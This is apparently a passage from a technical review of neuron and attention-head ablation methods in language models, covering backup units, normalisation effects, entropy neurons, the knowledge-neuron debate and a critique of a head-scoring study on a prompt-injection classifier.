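They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the answers to true and false statements. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their activation on one statement towards their activation on a matching statement of the opposite kind. At each step they measured how much 81 later units (neurons and other directions in the weights) contributed to the correct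 answer. They describe a unit's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activation, 0 halfway, and −1 when they have the activation for the opposite answer. A unit with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core neurons' signal weakens.

The units' contributions changed roughly in a straight line with $\lambda$, whereas a flat stretch followed by a jump would be expected if damage switched the units on. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 fairly well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

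This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task. It is weaker evidence for a general law, because the study tested only true-or-false answers at one token, apart from a smaller test on GPT-2 Small. The researchers also chose the later units because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ in the rest of the network.

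Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. Both figures may be right. Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits, which is less sensitive to the normalisation divisor. Also, replacing a neuron's activation with its activation from another statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

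### Finding the backups

If a backup contributes nothing in the intact model, no score computed on that model can find it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each unit twice. They ablate it in the intact model, ablate it again after removing a set $S$ of components already known to matter, and calculate how much its effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

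Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's predictions.

One test of the growth score used indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified three main heads that write the correct name and eight backups. Ablating the three main heads changed the correct name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The growth score identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best score from the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the growth score's AUROC to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

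This test used attention heads, and ablating every MLP neuron twice would take too many runs. But a version that compared gradient scores in the two conditions did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.938. That suggests a practical procedure for neurons, which is to compute gradient scores, ablate the best candidates, recompute the scores, and look for neurons whose scores have risen sharply. None of these studies tried it on MLP neurons.

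Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit were active counterweights. These descriptions can be compatible. A unit with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes 1 − 1 = 0 in the intact model and 1 when $\lambda$ is 0. It looks dormant in the intact model because the two parts of its contribution cancel, and it appears to become active when the signal is removed.

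### Low score, large effect

A neuron with a low weight-and-activation score may still affect the output through later layers. Such neurons usually have high gradient scores, unless saturation has flattened the gradient. To check where the effect comes from, we can ablate the neuron while holding the outputs of later attention and MLP blocks at their original values. If the effect disappears, the neuron was acting through those blocks.

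If the effect survives, it may come from the final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* tests for this in the last MLP block, where no later block can interfere. The researchers set a neuron to its mean and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss, first letting the final divisor change and then holding it fixed. The share of the effect that passes through the divisor is

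$$1 - \frac{\text{effect with the divisor fixed}}{\text{effect with the divisor free}}$$

If a neuron changes the loss by 0.050 when the divisor is free to vary and by 0.005 when it is fixed, 90 percent of the neuron's effect depends on the divisor. An experiment in GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random ones on 25,600 tokens. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed most of the effect for some of the entropy neurons.

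In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, which the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Anyone who ranks neurons by direct effect can therefore look for neurons whose output weights have a large norm and lie mostly in such directions, and test them separately.

Entropy neurons also show how the choice of outcome measure can hide an effect. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three of them in GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions fell by more than 3 percent, while the loss changed by only 0.1 percent. Researchers could reasonably ignore these neurons when studying whether the model makes correct predictions, but not when studying its confidence.

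A neuron can regulate a model's confidence without explaining why two models differ in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, which often differ in confidence. The two sets of neurons overlapped heavily and had similar weights, which the paper takes as a sign that they can't explain the difference. But the same neurons could have different activations in the two versions, so similar weights don't rule them out. Swapping the neurons' activations between versions would be a better test.

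The paper on entropy neurons also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. Such a neuron could easily get a high score for a concept with mostly rare words, such as medical terms, without having any particular connection to medicine. Comparing the concept's words with other words of similar frequency would remove most of this score.

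### Large effect, wrong explanation: unusual activations and general damage

An ablation can put the model in a state that no text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda give this as one reason to avoid zero ablation, which changed the length of the residual stream more than the alternatives did. Zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. No later attention or MLP block could have compensated, so the increase must have come from the normalisation.

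Ahmad and colleagues show that zero can also be far from neutral with respect to the concept. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on the matching opposite statement, replacing it with $v$ corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false one. On the true statement, lowering the activation to 3 would already produce the neuron's normal signal for "false", and lowering it to 0 moves it two and a half times as far, to $\lambda = -4$. On the false statement, lowering it from 3 to 0 strengthens the normal signal for "false". Setting the neuron to zero therefore pushes both statements towards "false" rather than removing the signal, so the model will do worse on true statements and possibly better on false ones. Setting it to 4, halfway between its two normal values,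 would remove the distinction.

Repeating the ablation with mean or counterfactual values, as Yavuz did for the capital questions, shows which effects appear only when activations are set to zero. Repeating it with the normalisation divisor held fixed shows how much of the effect comes from changes in that divisor.

Another possibility is that the neurons matter to every task. When Onami and colleagues suppressed the top 0.5 percent of neurons for one task in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy on almost all seven tasks fell close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons on each task's list were on all seven lists. After the researchers removed the shared neurons, suppressing those left on one task's list mainly harmed that task. This is much better evidence that the neurons are specific to a task than the original drop in accuracy, although neurons shared by six of the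 seven tasks would still be on the lists.

Measuring accuracy also makes these results harder to interpret, because even an unaltered model may fail to give usable answers. Before any suppression, Gemma-4-E4B answered 0.76 percent of questions correctly on PIQA, a test with two options per question. Measuring the difference between the options' logits would avoid this problem.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

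An intervention can succeed even at a neuron that carries no information about the concept. In the three-neuron example, raising neuron A from 8 to 18 when the concept is absent lifts the outcome from 4 to 9, the same value as when the concept is present. But A's normal activation is the same on every input, so it can't be used to tell whether an input contains the concept.

This problem is central to the argument over whether individual neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues searched for "knowledge neurons" in BERT by using several differently worded fill-in-the-blank prompts for each fact and keeping the neurons that scored highly on many of them, usually only a few per fact. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31 percent. Dai and colleagues concluded that the neurons express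 the facts and tried to use them to update and erase facts without retraining the model.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model recalls a fact helps with changing that fact. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores the model's original internal state at one place to see how much of the correct answer returns. They then compared these results with how well editing each layer's weights changed the answer. Causal tracing was almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact in that layer, because the edit may override information from elsewhere. But the experiments tested layers rather than single neurons,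 and they don't show that causal tracing identified the wrong places for recalling a fact.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, criticised the claim about neurons more directly. They applied the same method to grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, and found neurons much as it had for facts. Changing these neurons shifted probabilities, but often not enough to change the model's answer. They also tested a stronger method of editing facts and found that the new fact often didn't carry over to the reversed relation or to synonyms. They concluded that MLP weights store linguistic and factual patterns in how words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

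Whether this refutes Dai and colleagues depends on what "knowledge" means. Their interventions support a causal role for the neurons if knowledge is a tendency to give the right answer to certain prompts. But changing the probability of one answer doesn't test whether the model has information it can also use in reversed questions and inferences.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found that for many facts, differently worded questions led to different neurons. They proposed that the relevant neurons depend on the question and that attention helps select them. This weaker version of the idea explains some of the inconsistent results, but it gives up the claim that each fact has its own fixed set of neurons.

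A 2026 result also fits a narrower claim, that small groups of neurons mostly handle patterns of words. An automatic classifier sorted the neuron groups that Shilov and colleagues had found in Llama-3.1-8B by function. It assigned 42.3 percent of the groups to common phrases, 19.5 percent to suppressing particular words, and only 3.7 percent to retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts, copying and arithmetic. However, the search used only the last token of each prompt, so it may have missed facts that the model retrieves earlier.

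Onami and colleagues found influential units in different places in different models. In two Gemma models, these units tended to be in the middle MLP blocks, where earlier studies had located facts, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Olmo-3 they were concentrated in the attention blocks' queries and keys. The researchers suggest that their longer and more complex prompts explain the difference from earlier work. However, within each model the pattern was similar across all seven tasks, so the choice of model seems to matter more than they acknowledge. They would need to run short factual prompts through the same models to separate the two explanations.

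To claim that a neuron stores a fact, we need to show that its activation or effect is specific to that fact, that the result holds for new wordings, and that changing the neuron affects not just the probability of one answer but also other answers that follow from the fact.

### A combined score for attention heads

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) proposed a new score for attention heads, and their results illustrate how hard it is to explain a small ablation effect. They studied a version of the language model DeBERTa trained to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. They score head $h$ in layer $k$ as

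$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h} \times C_{k,h} \times \alpha_k$$

where $\Delta$ is the dot product of the head's output with the direction from "harmless" to "injection". $C$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha$ is the layer's share of the attention contribution across all layers.

They ranked heads by the combined score, by $\Delta$ alone, and by the contribution $C$ alone. For each ranking, they ablated the top six heads for correctly detected injections and, separately, the top six for correctly accepted harmless prompts. The table gives the losses, with negative numbers for improvements.

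| Target group | Ranking | Fall in F1 | Correctly detected injections lost | Correctly accepted harmless prompts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Injections | $\Delta$ alone | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Injections | $C$ alone | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Harmless prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Harmless prompts | $\Delta$ alone | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
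| Harmless prompts | $C$ alone | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

The paper concludes that the combined score leads to the largest loss of performance. That is true for injections, but for harmless prompts $\Delta$ alone caused a larger fall in F1. Ablating the heads that the combined score selected for harmless prompts lost only nine correct decisions out of about 20,000 on those prompts, but 138 correctly detected injections. With differences this small and no comparison with random heads, the experiment doesn't show that combining the measures helps.

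Bouger and colleagues suggest that the effects are small because the network has redundant heads that compensate. They didn't test this, and the way the score is calculated could also explain the small effects. $\Delta$ already includes the size of the head's output, so multiplying it by two further measures of size favours large outputs over relevant ones. A head with $\Delta = 2$ that supplies 10 percent of its layer's output gets a lower score than a head in the same layer with $\Delta = 1$ that supplies 30 percent, although the first head pushes the prediction twice as hard.

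Some heads also push in different directions on different prompts. For correctly accepted harmless prompts, head 6 in the last layer ranked first on both the "injection" and "harmless" lists. Ablating it would help on some prompts and hurt on others, so the overall effect could be small even if nothing compensated for its removal.

In four of the table's six rows, the altered classifier missed more injections but accepted more harmless prompts. The ablation may therefore have made it label more prompts harmless overall, without making it much worse at telling the two kinds apart. Comparing AUROC before and after the ablation would test this, because adding the same amount to every prompt's score doesn't change AUROC. Testing for redundancy would require ablating larger sets of neurons and recalculating the scores after each ablation.

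### Matching the pattern to a test

| Pattern | Possible cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, little effect | Redundant neurons | Ablate larger sets and measure a logit difference | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects |
| High score, little effect | Saturated outcome | Replace probability or divergence with a logit difference | Single effects appear and roughly add up |
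| High score, little effect | Backup or erasure in later layers | Measure later units' contributions before and after ablation | They rise from zero (backup) or from a negative value (erasure) |
| High score, little effect | Change in the final divisor | Repeat with the divisor fixed | The effect becomes larger |
| Low direct score, large effect | Action through later layers | Hold later blocks' outputs fixed | The effect disappears |
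| Low direct score, large effect | Action through normalisation | Hold only the final divisor fixed | The effect disappears |
| Large effect with zero ablation | Constant or unusual activation | Use the mean and counterfactual values | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Large effect on the target task | General damage | Test related and unrelated tasks | Other tasks suffer as much |
| Forcing the neuron produces the concept | A push from a neuron that doesn't carry the information | Swap in its activation from a matched input without the concept | The outcome stays the same |
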